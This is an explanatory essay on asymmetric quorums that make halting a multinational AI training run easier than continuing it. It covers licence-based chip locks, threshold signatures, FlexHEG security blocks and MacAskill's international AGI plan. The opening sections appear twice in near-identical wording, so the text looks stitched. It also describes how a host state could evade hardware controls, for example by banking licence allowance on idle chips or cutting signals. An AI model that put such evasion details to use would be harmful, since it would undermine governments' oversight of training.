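# Asymmetric quorums that make halting AI training easier than continuing it

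## What is an asymmetric quorum, and who has proposed one for AI training?

A quorum is the number of members of a group who must agree before a decision takes effect. Under an asymmetric quorum, a few members, perhaps only one, can stop an activity, but continuing or restarting it requires the agreement of many more. Writers on AI governance have suggested roughly this kind of rule for a project in which several governments jointly train a very powerful AI system and none trusts another to control it alone. Nobody has built such a quorum system for AI. The proposals appear in papers, draft treaties and working notes, and most specify only part of the rule.

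Computer scientists already use "asymmetric quorum" to mean something else. In Christian Cachin and Björn Tackmann's work on distributed computing, each party in a network chooses which other parties it trusts, so the quorums differ from one party to the next. The governments behind a shared training run would all have the same list of members and the same thresholds, but stopping the run would be easier than continuing it.

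### A shared run and its keys

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. It adjusts the model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that makes up most of the model, step by step until the model does its tasks well. A frontier training run uses a huge number of specialised chips for months. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a run in 2030 could occupy tens of millions of top-end chips, draw five gigawatts of power and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Such costs are one reason governments might pool their money.

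Engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training. Halting a run therefore loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, and the engineers can resume from there a week or a year later. Checkpoints are also a target for theft, because anyone with a recent one and enough chips can finish the run without the partners.

Suppose five governments share a training run. Each is a custodian and holds one key, a secret number it uses to sign messages in a way machines can check. An m-of-n rule requires signatures from at least m of the n keys before an action can proceed, so under a 3-of-5 rule any three custodians can act but two cannot. A custodian with some of the run's machines on its territory is a host and, unlike the other custodians, physically controls the building they are in.

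### Continue, halt, resume

The custodians of a training run face at least three decisions. Continuing the run requires c of them to agree, halting it requires h, and resuming it after a halt requires r. In an asymmetric quorum, h is smaller than both c and r, whereas a symmetric rule requires the same number to halt as to continue, such as 3 of 5.

At least one draft treaty treats approving, pausing and resuming a training run as separate steps. In its training article, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires inspectors to approve larger runs in writing before training starts. If monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, a central treaty body can order a pause that lasts until it considers the run safe. A government that discovers a run above the treaty's limits must halt it, and the run may resume only with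 that body's approval. Since the same body orders pauses and approves resumptions, any asymmetry would have to come from its voting rule.

How c and h relate depends on how the machines get their permission. Take the case in which permission expires: the chips run on a licence, a signed message good for a week, say, and they stop if no fresh one arrives. Renewal takes c signatures out of n. If k custodians withhold theirs, at most n − k signatures remain, and renewal fails as soon as n − k is smaller than c. The smallest k for which that happens is the halt threshold:

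h = n − c + 1

Nobody has to vote to halt anything. A large enough group of custodians simply declines to sign. With five custodians the possibilities are these:

| Signatures needed to continue (c) | Refusals that halt the run (h) | Refusals the run survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two thresholds always add up to n + 1, so each extra signature required for renewal reduces the number of custodians needed to stop the run by one. Only the first row is symmetric. No symmetric version exists for an even number of custodians. With four, the closest options are c = 3 and h = 2, or c = 2 and h = 3.

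When a decision needs k of n votes, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the number at n − k, which is one too few. With five voters and k = 4, a single refusal still leaves the four votes needed, so blocking takes two.

### When neither side has the numbers

A run can instead continue until the custodians send an order to stop. The designers then choose h directly, and it takes n − h + 1 custodians to keep the run going by refusing to sign the order. If every custodian always answers, the two arrangements can behave identically. With five custodians, for example, it takes two objectors to stop the run, whether continuing requires a licence with four signatures or stopping requires an order with two.

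An expiring licence and a stop order give different results when a custodian doesn't respond, because silence counts as refusal under the licence and as consent under the stop order. Suppose one of five custodians objects, another is unreachable, and three are content for training to continue. The licence gets three signatures, too few to renew it, so training stops. Under the other scheme, the stop order gets one signature, too few to take effect, so training continues.

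The default matters even when everyone votes, if the designers set a high threshold for both halting and continuing. Suppose a treaty requires four of five custodians to agree to halt the run and four of five to agree to continue it, and the custodians split 3–2. Neither side has four votes, so the run stops if its permission expires without renewal, and continues if stopping it requires an order. Two custodians can therefore halt the run under the first default and keep it going under the second, even though the treaty sets the same threshold for both decisions. The rule is incomplete unless it also specifies the default.

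Aarne and Petrie make a related point about restrictions on what chips may compute. If every major state must sign a new restriction before it takes effect, the state most willing to take risks sets the level of caution for all of them, and a larger group is likely to include a bolder state. If every state must sign for training to continue, the most cautious state sets the level instead. Both rules require unanimity, but without it the first blocks the restriction and the second stops training.

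If one custodian out of five can halt the run and any three can restart it, the other four can reverse a halt soon after it is ordered. For a halt to hold against everyone except the custodians who ordered it, the remaining n − h must be too few to resume, so r must be at least n − h + 1. With five custodians, resuming must take all five if one can halt, and four if halting takes two. Expiring permission already satisfies this condition, provided that a lapsed licence takes the same c signatures as a current one, because c equals n − h + 1. With a separate stop order, the designers have to choose r, and a lower value turns the halt into a delay. That may be all they want, since a delay gives them time to look at the evidence.

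Designers can also set r above c. With c = 4 and r = 5, it takes two refusals to stop a running system but only one to keep it stopped. After any lapse, even an accidental one, each custodian therefore has a veto that it did not have before.

### Two fears

One reason to want such a rule is the fear that nobody will be able to stop a dangerous training run. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the ability to restrain AI development as something governments can lose. It defines preserving that ability as ensuring that major governments could still restrict further frontier development sufficiently if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks. Under the paper's plan, governments would prepare by moving all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking chip production so that only those centres receive new chips, restricting research that would undermine the arrangement,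 and verifying one another's compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems.

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale in a shared run. Evidence of danger may reach one or two custodians first, or only one or two may take it seriously. A majority rule makes them wait for others to agree, while a low h lets them halt the run without waiting.

The other fear is that one host takes over the run. If half the machines are in one country and the model turns out to be extraordinarily valuable, that country's government might send soldiers to the data centre and finish the training itself. Its partners would therefore want to be able to stop the machines without the host's consent, and they would want a continue threshold that the host cannot meet alone. Under expiring permission, the formula gives both a low h and a high c, which I think explains much of the idea's appeal, at least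 as long as the host cannot get round the locks.

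## What is an asymmetric quorum, and who has proposed one for AI training?

A quorum is the number of members of a group who must agree before a decision takes effect. Many groups use the same number for every decision. Under an asymmetric quorum, a few members, perhaps only one, can stop an activity, but continuing or restarting it requires the agreement of many more. Writers on AI governance have suggested rules of roughly this kind for a project in which several governments jointly train a very powerful AI system and none trusts the others to control it alone. Nobody has built such a quorum system for AI. The proposals are papers, draft treaties and working notes, and most specify only part of the rule.

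"Asymmetric quorum" already has a different meaning in distributed computing. In work by Christian Cachin and Björn Tackmann, each party in a network chooses which other parties it trusts, so the quorums differ from one party to the next. The governments behind a shared training run would all have the same list of members and the same thresholds, and the asymmetry would be between stopping and continuing.

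### A shared run and its keys

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. It adjusts the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that make up most of the model, step by step until the model does its tasks well. Frontier training runs use a huge number of specialised chips for months. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a run in 2030 could use tens of millions of top-end chips, draw five gigawatts of power and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Costs on that scale are one reason governments might pool their money.

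Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Halting a run therefore loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, and the engineers can resume from there a week or a year later. Checkpoints also make the project worth stealing from, because anyone with a recent one and enough chips can finish the run without the partners.

Suppose five governments share an AI training run. Each is a custodian and holds one key, a secret number it uses to sign messages that machines can check. An m-of-n rule requires signatures from m of the n keys before an action can happen, so under a 3-of-5 rule any three custodians can act, but two cannot. A custodian with some of the run's machines on its territory is a host and, unlike the other custodians, physically controls the building they are in.

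### Continue, halt, resume

The custodians of a training run make at least three decisions: whether to continue it, whether to halt it, and whether to resume it after a halt. Continuing requires the agreement of c custodians, halting requires h, and resuming requires r. A symmetric rule sets the same number for halting and continuing, such as 3 of 5. Under an asymmetric quorum, h is smaller than c or r.

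At least one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats starting, pausing and resuming a training run as separate steps. Its training article requires inspectors to approve larger runs in writing before they start. If monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, a central treaty body can order a pause that lasts until the body considers the run safe. A government that discovers a run above the treaty's limits must halt it, and the run may resume only with the central body's approval. Since the same body orders pauses and approves resumptions, any asymmetry would have to come from its own voting rule.

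How c and h relate depends on how the machines get their permission. Take the case in which permission expires: the chips run on a licence, a signed message good for a week, say, and they stop if no fresh one arrives. Renewal takes c signatures out of n. If k custodians withhold theirs, at most n − k signatures remain, and renewal fails as soon as n − k is smaller than c. The smallest k for which that happens is the halt threshold:

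h = n − c + 1

Nobody has to vote to halt anything. A large enough group of custodians simply declines to sign. With five custodians the possibilities are these:

| Signatures needed to continue (c) | Refusals that halt the run (h) | Refusals the run survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two thresholds always add up to n + 1, so each extra signature required for renewal reduces the number needed to stop the run by one. Only the first row is symmetric. An even number of custodians can't have a symmetric quorum. With four custodians, the closest options are c = 3 and h = 2, or c = 2 and h = 3.

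*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses votes that need k of n approvals to pass, and gives n − k as the number of voters who can block. With five voters and k = 4, that would be one. But a single refusal still leaves the four approvals needed to pass, so blocking takes two.

### When neither side has the numbers

A run can instead continue until the custodians order it to stop. The designers then choose h directly, and n − h + 1 custodians can keep the run going by refusing to sign the order. If every custodian always answers, the two arrangements can behave identically. With five custodians, for example, it takes two objectors to stop the run, whether continuing requires a licence with four signatures or stopping requires an order with two.

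A custodian's silence counts as refusal under a licence that expires unless renewed, but as consent under a system of stop orders. Suppose one of five custodians objects to further training, another is unreachable, and three are content. The licence gets three signatures, too few to renew it, so training stops. A stop order gets one signature, too few to take effect, so training continues.

If a rule sets a high threshold both for halting a training run and for continuing it, the outcome can depend on the default even when everyone votes. For example, a treaty might require four of five custodians to agree to halt a run and four of five to agree to continue it. If they split 3–2 in either direction, neither side has enough votes. The run then stops if its permission expires, but continues if stopping it requires an order. Two custodians can therefore halt the run under the first default or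 keep it going under the second, even though the thresholds are equal. The rule needs to specify the default as well as the thresholds.

Aarne and Petrie make a related point about restrictions on what chips may compute. If a new restriction takes effect only when every major state signs it, the state most willing to take risks sets the level of caution for all of them, and a larger group of signatories is likely to include a bolder state. If training can continue only when every state signs, the most cautious state sets the level. Both rules require unanimity, but without it the first rule blocks the new restriction and the second stops training.

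Custodians who did not order a halt can overturn it if there are enough of them to meet the resume threshold. For example, if one custodian out of five can halt the run and any three can restart it, the other four can restart it over the objector's opposition. To prevent this, the resume threshold r must be at least n − h + 1, where n is the number of custodians and h is the number needed to halt. With five custodians, all five must agree to resume if one can halt, and four must agree if halting takes two. Expiring permission already meets this condition, provided that a lapsed licence takes the same c signatures as a current one, because c equals n − h + 1. With a separate stop order, the designers have to choose r, and if they set it too low, the halt may only delay the run. That may be all they want, since a delay gives time to look at the evidence.

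Designers can also set r above c. With c = 4 and r = 5, it takes two refusals to stop a running system but only one to keep it stopped. After any lapse, even an accidental one, each custodian therefore has a veto that it lacked while the system was running.

### Two fears

One reason to want such a rule is the fear that nobody will be able to stop a dangerous training run. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments have to preserve their ability to restrict frontier AI development sufficiently, in case major governments come to believe that continuing it poses unacceptable risks. Under its plan, governments would prepare by moving all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking chip production so that only those centres receive new chips, restricting research that would undermine the arrangement, and verifying one another's compliance. People could keep using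 existing AI systems.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a shared training run. One or two custodians may see evidence of danger before the others do, or may be the only ones who take it seriously. A low h lets them halt the run without waiting for a majority to agree.

The other fear is that one host takes over the training run. For example, half the machines might be in one country, and its government could occupy the data centre and finish the training for itself if the model turned out to be extraordinarily valuable. Its partners would want a way to halt training that the host cannot veto, and a continue threshold that the host cannot meet alone. The formula gives both a low halt threshold (h) and a high continue threshold (c) under expiring permission, which explains much of the idea's appeal, at least while the host cannot get round the locks.

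### Approval at the start

AI safety researchers were discussing shared control over a system's execution by 2020. In the simplest case, a program will not run until several people have entered their passwords. The rule for shutdown can range from requiring all the overseers to agree to letting any one of them act alone, and different systems may call for different rules. If each overseer can act alone, and they often doubt that the system is working properly or disagree about it, they will shut down their parts so often that the system is useless and nobody has a reason to share it. Once a society depends on the system, whoever gets hold of the off-switch can also use it for extortion.

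Much of the later work concerns starting a run. Belfield imagines an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members might build multiparty control into the hardware. The chips for a training run would start working only after all parties had cryptographically approved the workload, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". His main purpose is to make smuggled chips worthless, since a thief could not collect the approvals. In the notation above, starting takes n of n. Belfield does not extend the veto to a run in progress, and if the parties approve only once, none of them can veto the run after it starts.

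Belfield also describes a second institution, a partnership led by the United States that would carry out frontier runs itself, on machines in the United States. This one has no veto. He considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks the United States would more likely decide after notifying or consulting its allies, who could raise concerns and could always leave.

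Requiring everyone's signature prevents any single actor from launching something dangerous, but it has the well-known drawback of also giving each signatory the power to block the whole project. Other schemes that gave many stakeholders a veto have ended up blocking the progress their designers wanted. The signatories also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and some of that information is secret. Both problems get worse when signatories can veto the run every week, but the weekly veto also makes the rule useful against dangers that appear partway through.

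In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale and put multiparty cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", meaning a concept without a clear path to implementation. No prototype exists. According to Ansari, designers would still have to work out how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, and what happens when a signatory does not respond, which determines whether training stops or continues by default.

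Shared control can also make halting harder. In the same survey, Ansari discusses switching chips off remotely and expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one country control of the switch. One remedy would require several independent jurisdictions to agree before any chips are switched off, though nobody has designed this in detail either. Such a rule raises h, which protects chip owners against a wrongful shutdown but leaves a government with good evidence of danger unable to shut the chips down alone.

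Other schemes require the quorum at the end of the process. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. The developers can train and evaluate the model but need outside approval to deploy or transfer it. In a more advanced version, several parties would have to authorise the release jointly. This adds a fourth decision, release, to the three above. It doesn't give the other parties power over the run itself, which the developers could complete even if every other party objected.

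### Permission that runs out

Aarne and Petrie give the clearest example of the renewal mechanism. They describe chips with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. In their basic version, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset has a limited lifetime, for example three months, and a chip locks down when its ruleset expires. Any one of the n approvers could therefore shut down the entire industry by declining to sign, so c = n and h = 1.

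Aarne and Petrie mostly regard this as a problem. An approver could extract excessive concessions from the others as the deadline approached. Worse, an approver that had secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everybody else's. So they let some fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the life of the current ruleset. If an extension takes only one signature, then c = 1 and h = n, and a shutdown requires every approver to withhold its signature. If there are three approvers and an extension takes two signatures, two approvers can still withhold theirs to extract concessions from the third.

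A low threshold for extensions makes one kind of cheating possible. After new evidence of danger, all the approvers might agree on stricter rules, and one of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer agreement existed. Making permission easy to renew protects the run against blackmail but weakens the ability to halt it, whatever the value of c.

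Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto without these repairs. They suggest that it could be seen as desirable, because AI development would then go ahead only with the consent of all the major stakeholders, which may be a fair demand to make of a technology with possibly existential consequences for everyone. They think this is more practicable if the veto covers only chips for research and development, so that a stop does not affect deployed systems. This is the most extreme form of asymmetric quorum. Yet in a passage on preventing abuse of power in the same report, they suggest that a signed licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip working, so that only a consensus among those states could disable anyone's chips. The veto is meant to guard against reckless development, and the licence rule against a government that switches off its rivals' chips.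 Aarne and Petrie do not say which danger should take priority when the same chips are exposed to both.

### Nine founders and a kill switch

The most concrete plan for a shared training run is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and calls it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The plan combines votes, keys and off-switches, each with a different threshold.

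The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent of the equity would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to later members, though companies would get no votes. Half of the computing hardware would be in the United States. MacAskill wants the project to be able to slow down at critical points, and thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. To prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists, he proposes installing kill switches in them and encrypting the weights, with each founder holding a part.

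| Decision | Agreement required | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most decisions | More than half of the votes | The United States alone |
| Major decisions | Two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | Any four founders |
| Using the kill switches | Perhaps one founder | Unspecified |
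| Restarting after a halt | Unspecified | Unspecified |

The row on decryption follows from the formula. Decrypting the weights takes six of the nine founders, so any four (9 − 6 + 1) can block it. For the method, a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, points to Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret into nine parts so that any six reconstruct it and any five reveal nothing. But the four founders can't halt a run in progress by refusing to decrypt, because its weights are already in usable form on the chips, so halting is left to the kill switches.

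In the note, "leadership from all founding members" have access to the switches. This most naturally means that any one leader can use them, which would make h = 1, but it could also mean that the leaders must act together. h cannot be as high as nine, because a switch that required American participation would be useless against an American takeover. It could still be anything from one to eight, and a custodian would mainly want to know which before joining.

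The plan is even less clear about restarting. The major decisions include alignment targets, deployment and the release of weights, and a longer list in the draft treaty adds matters such as amendments and the enforcement of the project's agreements. Neither list mentions halting or restarting, though both are open-ended and "enforcement" might cover a halt. If neither covers restarting, it is an ordinary decision, which the United States can order with its own 52 per cent. The encryption might still prevent this, because if the only surviving checkpoints are locked, six of the nine founders have to agree before anyone can use them. One founder can therefore probably stop the run, and four can probably keep it stopped, but a founder without three allies can only delay it. A lone founder could block a restart only if restarting required the consent of all nine.

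The draft treaty in the appendix offers less protection than that. It doesn't mention kill switches or keys, and it requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but not the agreement of two thirds of the founders. That second condition would let any four founders block a decision. Without it, the eight founders other than the United States, who together hold 15 per cent of the votes, would need allies among the later members to reach the more than 33 per cent required to block anything.

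MacAskill tentatively thinks that an international project is feasible, but he has doubts about the kill switches. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, he concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept them and offers a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy its own share at any time if it believed that others were breaking the agreement. Every founder could therefore act alone, but one with a small share might remove only a small part of the run's computing power while the others carried on with the rest. No later vote could bring the destroyed chips back.

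## How can chips and keys enforce the rule?

A vote to halt a training run has no effect until the chips stop, and the chips are in a building that a host controls. If the host agrees with the vote, its engineers can shut the run down by hand. If it disagrees, the other custodians have to stop the chips remotely, either by sending a stop signal or by declining to renew a licence.

### Why the chips should be off by default

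A signature can prove that a stop signal is genuine, but it can't ensure that the signal reaches the chips. The host runs the data centre's network and can block the signal by unplugging a cable or filtering out the message, in which case the chips keep training.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report on a proposed security system for AI chips called FlexHEG, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that a time-limited licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it. Petrie (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* from the case of stolen chips. Nobody can reliably send an "off" message to shielded chips in an unknown place with no internet connection. The partners in a shared run would know where the chips are, but the host could still cut their connection.

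If chips need a licence to run, the host has to stay connected to keep training, because cutting the connection stops the chips. The host can't issue the licence itself without the custodians' keys.

Designers could try to make the stop signal work by having chips wait for regular confirmation that no stop order exists, but that confirmation would in effect be a licence. Designers can't use FlexHEG's self-destruct mechanism to carry out a stop order either. It disables a chip when someone breaks into its casing, and Petrie and colleagues keep it separate from the other electronics so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

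Stop signals are still useful because they are fast. A cooperative host's chips could halt within seconds of an order, while a licence might not expire for days. A shared project could use both, with the licence as the fallback for a host that ignores the order.

### One licence cycle

Petrie's design scatters thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as part of its addition or a switch that routes data. Each block goes through the same cycle independently:

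1. The block generates a 128-bit random number.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the authoriser, the body that decides whether the chip may run.
3. The authoriser signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid for that number, the block adds a fixed amount to its stored usage allowance.
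6. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero the block stops performing its operation, and the chip can no longer compute properly.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates a chance of about 1 in 10²⁵ that a new number matches one with an existing licence. Stealing the public key wouldn't let a thief produce licences, because the key can only check them.

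The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the chip needs a new licence after every power cut, even if the custodians renewed its last one an hour earlier.

The allowance counts operations, not days, so an idle chip keeps its permission. A host that expected a refusal could leave some chips idle, keep collecting licences for them, and use the saved allowance later. In the second FlexHEG report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) raise this problem for any lock that counts a chip's cycles, and suggest requiring usage reports. A cap on the stored allowance would also help and wouldn't depend on honest reporting.

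The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie budgets under 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would add 400 million, or about 0.5 per cent, and Petrie estimates that they would take up under 1 per cent of the chip's area. Ansari thinks the budget looks tight once designers add the protections against physical attack that smartcards and payment terminals need. Even if those protections tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would equal only 1.5 per cent of the H100's transistor count. The extra design and testing may cost more than the extra transistors.

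Petrie uses so many blocks so that an attacker would have to get past most of them on every chip without damaging the working circuits beside them. He aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret, non-state project with roughly a billion dollars. He also considers a government that holds the chips and attacks them openly, which he calls the "ambitious" threat model. A host that seized the chips would fit this second model, since it would have the building, its own laboratories and possibly the engineers who designed the chip. Petrie gives good reasons to expect that unlocking a whole cluster would be slow and expensive, but no one has tested a finished chip against an attacker of that kind.

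### Replacing the authoriser with five custodians

Petrie leaves open who the authoriser is. He recommends a quorum of key-holders to guard against theft of the signing key, and mentions approval by several independent parties as future work. The only change his licence cycle needs to support a shared run is for the signature in step 3 to require c of the n custodians.

The simplest way is to collect separate signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this for updates to a chip's firmware, its built-in software. The chip stores a list of public keys and a required number, k. It skips signatures from anyone not on the list and repeat signatures from the same party, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. The same program would work for licences, with k equal to c.

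Custodians can also produce a single threshold signature. The chip then stores one public key and checks one signature, as it would with a single authoriser, and the custodians' signing scheme alone enforces the c-of-n rule.

A toy version of a 3-of-5 rule shows how this works. Let the private key be the number 7, and hide it as the starting height of a curve, f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². Each custodian receives the height of the curve at one point:

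| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the key | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, including its starting height. The first three shares give a starting height of 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. A curve with any starting height can pass through two points, so two custodians together learn nothing about the key. The scheme so far is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which Forethought suggests for the model's weights.

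Rebuilding the key would be a mistake here, because whoever held it could sign licences alone from then on. Threshold signing avoids this. In one well-known signature scheme, BLS, a signature is the private key multiplied by H, a mathematical object computed from the message. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the product to the key. The three custodians therefore send 10H, 15H and 22H, and anyone can combine them:

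3(10H) − 3(15H) + 22H = 7H

The result is the same signature the whole key would have produced, but no one has seen the 7 and each share is still secret. Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers. Real systems use numbers of about 77 digits and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

Anyone who drew the curve alone would know the key, so the custodians draw it together. Each custodian chooses a secret curve and sends every other custodian that curve's height at the recipient's point. Each then adds the heights it receives to its own curve's height at its own point. The five totals lie on the sum of the five curves, which nobody has seen in full.

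The number of terms in the curve's equation sets c, the number of shares needed to determine the curve. A curve with three terms needs three shares, and adding an x³ term raises c to four.

Petrie's blocks use a different signature scheme, ECDSA, whose formula is harder to split. Threshold versions exist, but the custodians' computers have to exchange several messages to produce each signature. A run on 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion signed licences at every renewal, or about 11,600 a second if the custodians renewed daily. They could reduce the load by signing one digest of many random numbers and sending each block a short proof that its own number was included, but the blocks would need more circuitry to check the proof.

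### Lost keys and secret licences

Separate signatures show which custodians signed. A BLS threshold signature is the same whichever three custodians sign, so a government could help license a run and later deny it. Custodians who want to hold one another to account may therefore prefer the list of keys.

The list also makes it easier to raise c. With threshold signatures, the custodians can issue new shares of the same key so that signing takes four shares instead of three. But any three custodians who kept their old shares can still sign with them. Raising c reliably requires a new public key in the chips, which is impossible if the manufacturer has built the old one in permanently.

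Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the signing key would disable the chips for good, and recommends keeping backups in different places. A quorum makes this easier to bring about, because a lost key has the same effect as a permanent refusal and the run ends once the number of lost keys reaches the halt threshold. With c = 5, a fire in one vault could end the run. Backups reduce this danger but give thieves more places to steal a key from.

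Any c custodians can also issue a licence without telling the others. Petrie and colleagues point out that a licence proves someone issued it, but proving that no licence exists is much harder. According to Petrie and Aarne, that proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds a copy of the private key. A group large enough to halt the run doesn't need such proof, because a valid licence can exist only if one of its members signed it or someone obtained a member's key. The number of keys a seizing host would have to obtain depends on c.

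### Making a restart harder

If the custodians want a resume threshold r above c, they can create separate signing keys for renewals and restarts and split them on different curves, so that a renewal takes c shares and a restart takes r. Each custodian holds a share of both keys. A security block would accept signatures from the renewal key while its allowance was above zero, and only from the restart key once the allowance had run out.

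In Petrie's design this would cause constant trouble, because large clusters have hardware faults all the time and the allowance is also zero after any loss of power. With c = 4 and r = 5, a technician who rebooted one server would need signatures from all five governments.

The chips therefore need to distinguish a halted run from a rebooted machine. FlexHEG adds a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can exchange authenticated messages with the other guarantee processors in the cluster. These processors could encrypt every checkpoint and hold the decryption key only while the run had a current licence. A crashed server could then rejoin the run under the ordinary licence. If the licence lapsed, all the processors would erase the key, and recovering it would require r custodians.

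The higher threshold would apply only after the current licence lapses. Until then, a custodian that has refused can change its mind, and c signatures are still enough to renew.

### How long the chips keep running

Chips can keep running on their current licence until it expires, even after the custodians refuse to renew it. Suppose each licence lasts L days and the custodians renew it every T days, where T is no longer than L. If the last custodian needed for a halt refuses just after a renewal, the chips run for another L days. If it refuses at a random moment between renewals, they run for another L − T/2 days on average.

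A seven-day licence that the custodians renew once a week delays a halt by up to seven days, and by three and a half on average. If they renew it every day, the longest delay is still seven days, but the average rises to six and a half. Early renewal protects the training run against late signatures, but it also means the chips can nearly always keep running for most of a week after the custodians stop renewing.

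The length of a licence limits how much training can take place after the decisive refusal. In a 100-day run, the limit is 1 per cent of the training with one-day licences and 7 per cent with one-week licences. If licences lasted three months, like the rulesets in Aarne and Petrie's example, a custodian that found evidence of danger in the second week might have no way to stop the run before it finished. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give the custodians time to restore a broken connection or deliver the data on physical storage devices.

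Petrie and Aarne note that short licences are a burden on data-centre operators, who may keep their most sensitive machines off the internet. They suggest one-way links that let licences in but nothing out. This works if each licence carries an expiry date and the chip has a trustworthy clock, but not for Petrie's blocks, which have to send their random numbers out first. He estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes and concedes that it may worry operators who want to be sure nothing leaks.

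A dated licence ends on a known day, however much computing the chips have done. A usage allowance limits how much computing they can do after the last renewal, but a host can spread that computing over a longer period by running the chips slowly. The allowance seems the better fit if the custodians are worried about what further training will do to the model, while a dated licence is more useful if they need to know when the machines will be off.

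### What the licence permits

Petrie and colleagues describe licences that need signatures from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them. With five custodians, these options correspond to c = 1, 3 and 5. Petrie and colleagues don't choose one, though they say that requiring a majority or all would ensure international accountability. Nothing in the mechanism prevents a threshold between a majority and all, such as 4 of 5.

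A licence can also cover a particular training run instead of any use of the chips. Petrie's blocks can't limit a licence this way, and he leaves the problem to future work. Without that limit, a host could use chips that all five custodians had licensed for the shared run to train something else. A refusal would also switch off everything the chips were doing, including services people rely on, so custodians would hesitate to refuse.

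FlexHEG addresses the second problem with a fallback that the reports call a baseline ruleset. If a licence lapsed, the chips would still work in small clusters, or run finished models that the authorities had approved, but would not do large-scale training. The fallback has to be correct from the start. Petrie and Aarne warn that the designers could not fix a security flaw in it without the cooperation of the chips' users, and a user who benefited from the flaw would have no reason to cooperate.

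### Who can rewrite the rule

FlexHEG chips accept firmware updates, which can change who signs licences and how many signatures a licence needs. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for updates that change the whole system and fewer signatures for those that adjust a setting within a fixed range.

If updates can change the voting rule, the threshold for updates limits every other threshold. Suppose continuing training requires signatures from four of five custodians, but an update requires only three. If two custodians refuse to renew the licence, the other three can sign an update that lowers the threshold for continuing to three, then sign the licence and carry on. To prevent this, updates that affect the voting rule must require at least as many signatures as continuing or resuming, whichever requires more.

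The unanimity rule in Aarne and Petrie's basic version satisfies this condition but lets one government block a necessary repair. They also consider approval by k of n votes, where some states have more votes than others and large companies perhaps have a few. They worry that the other voters could then combine against one state, for example by throttling a type of chip that it uses more than anyone else. They expect major states to insist on a veto.

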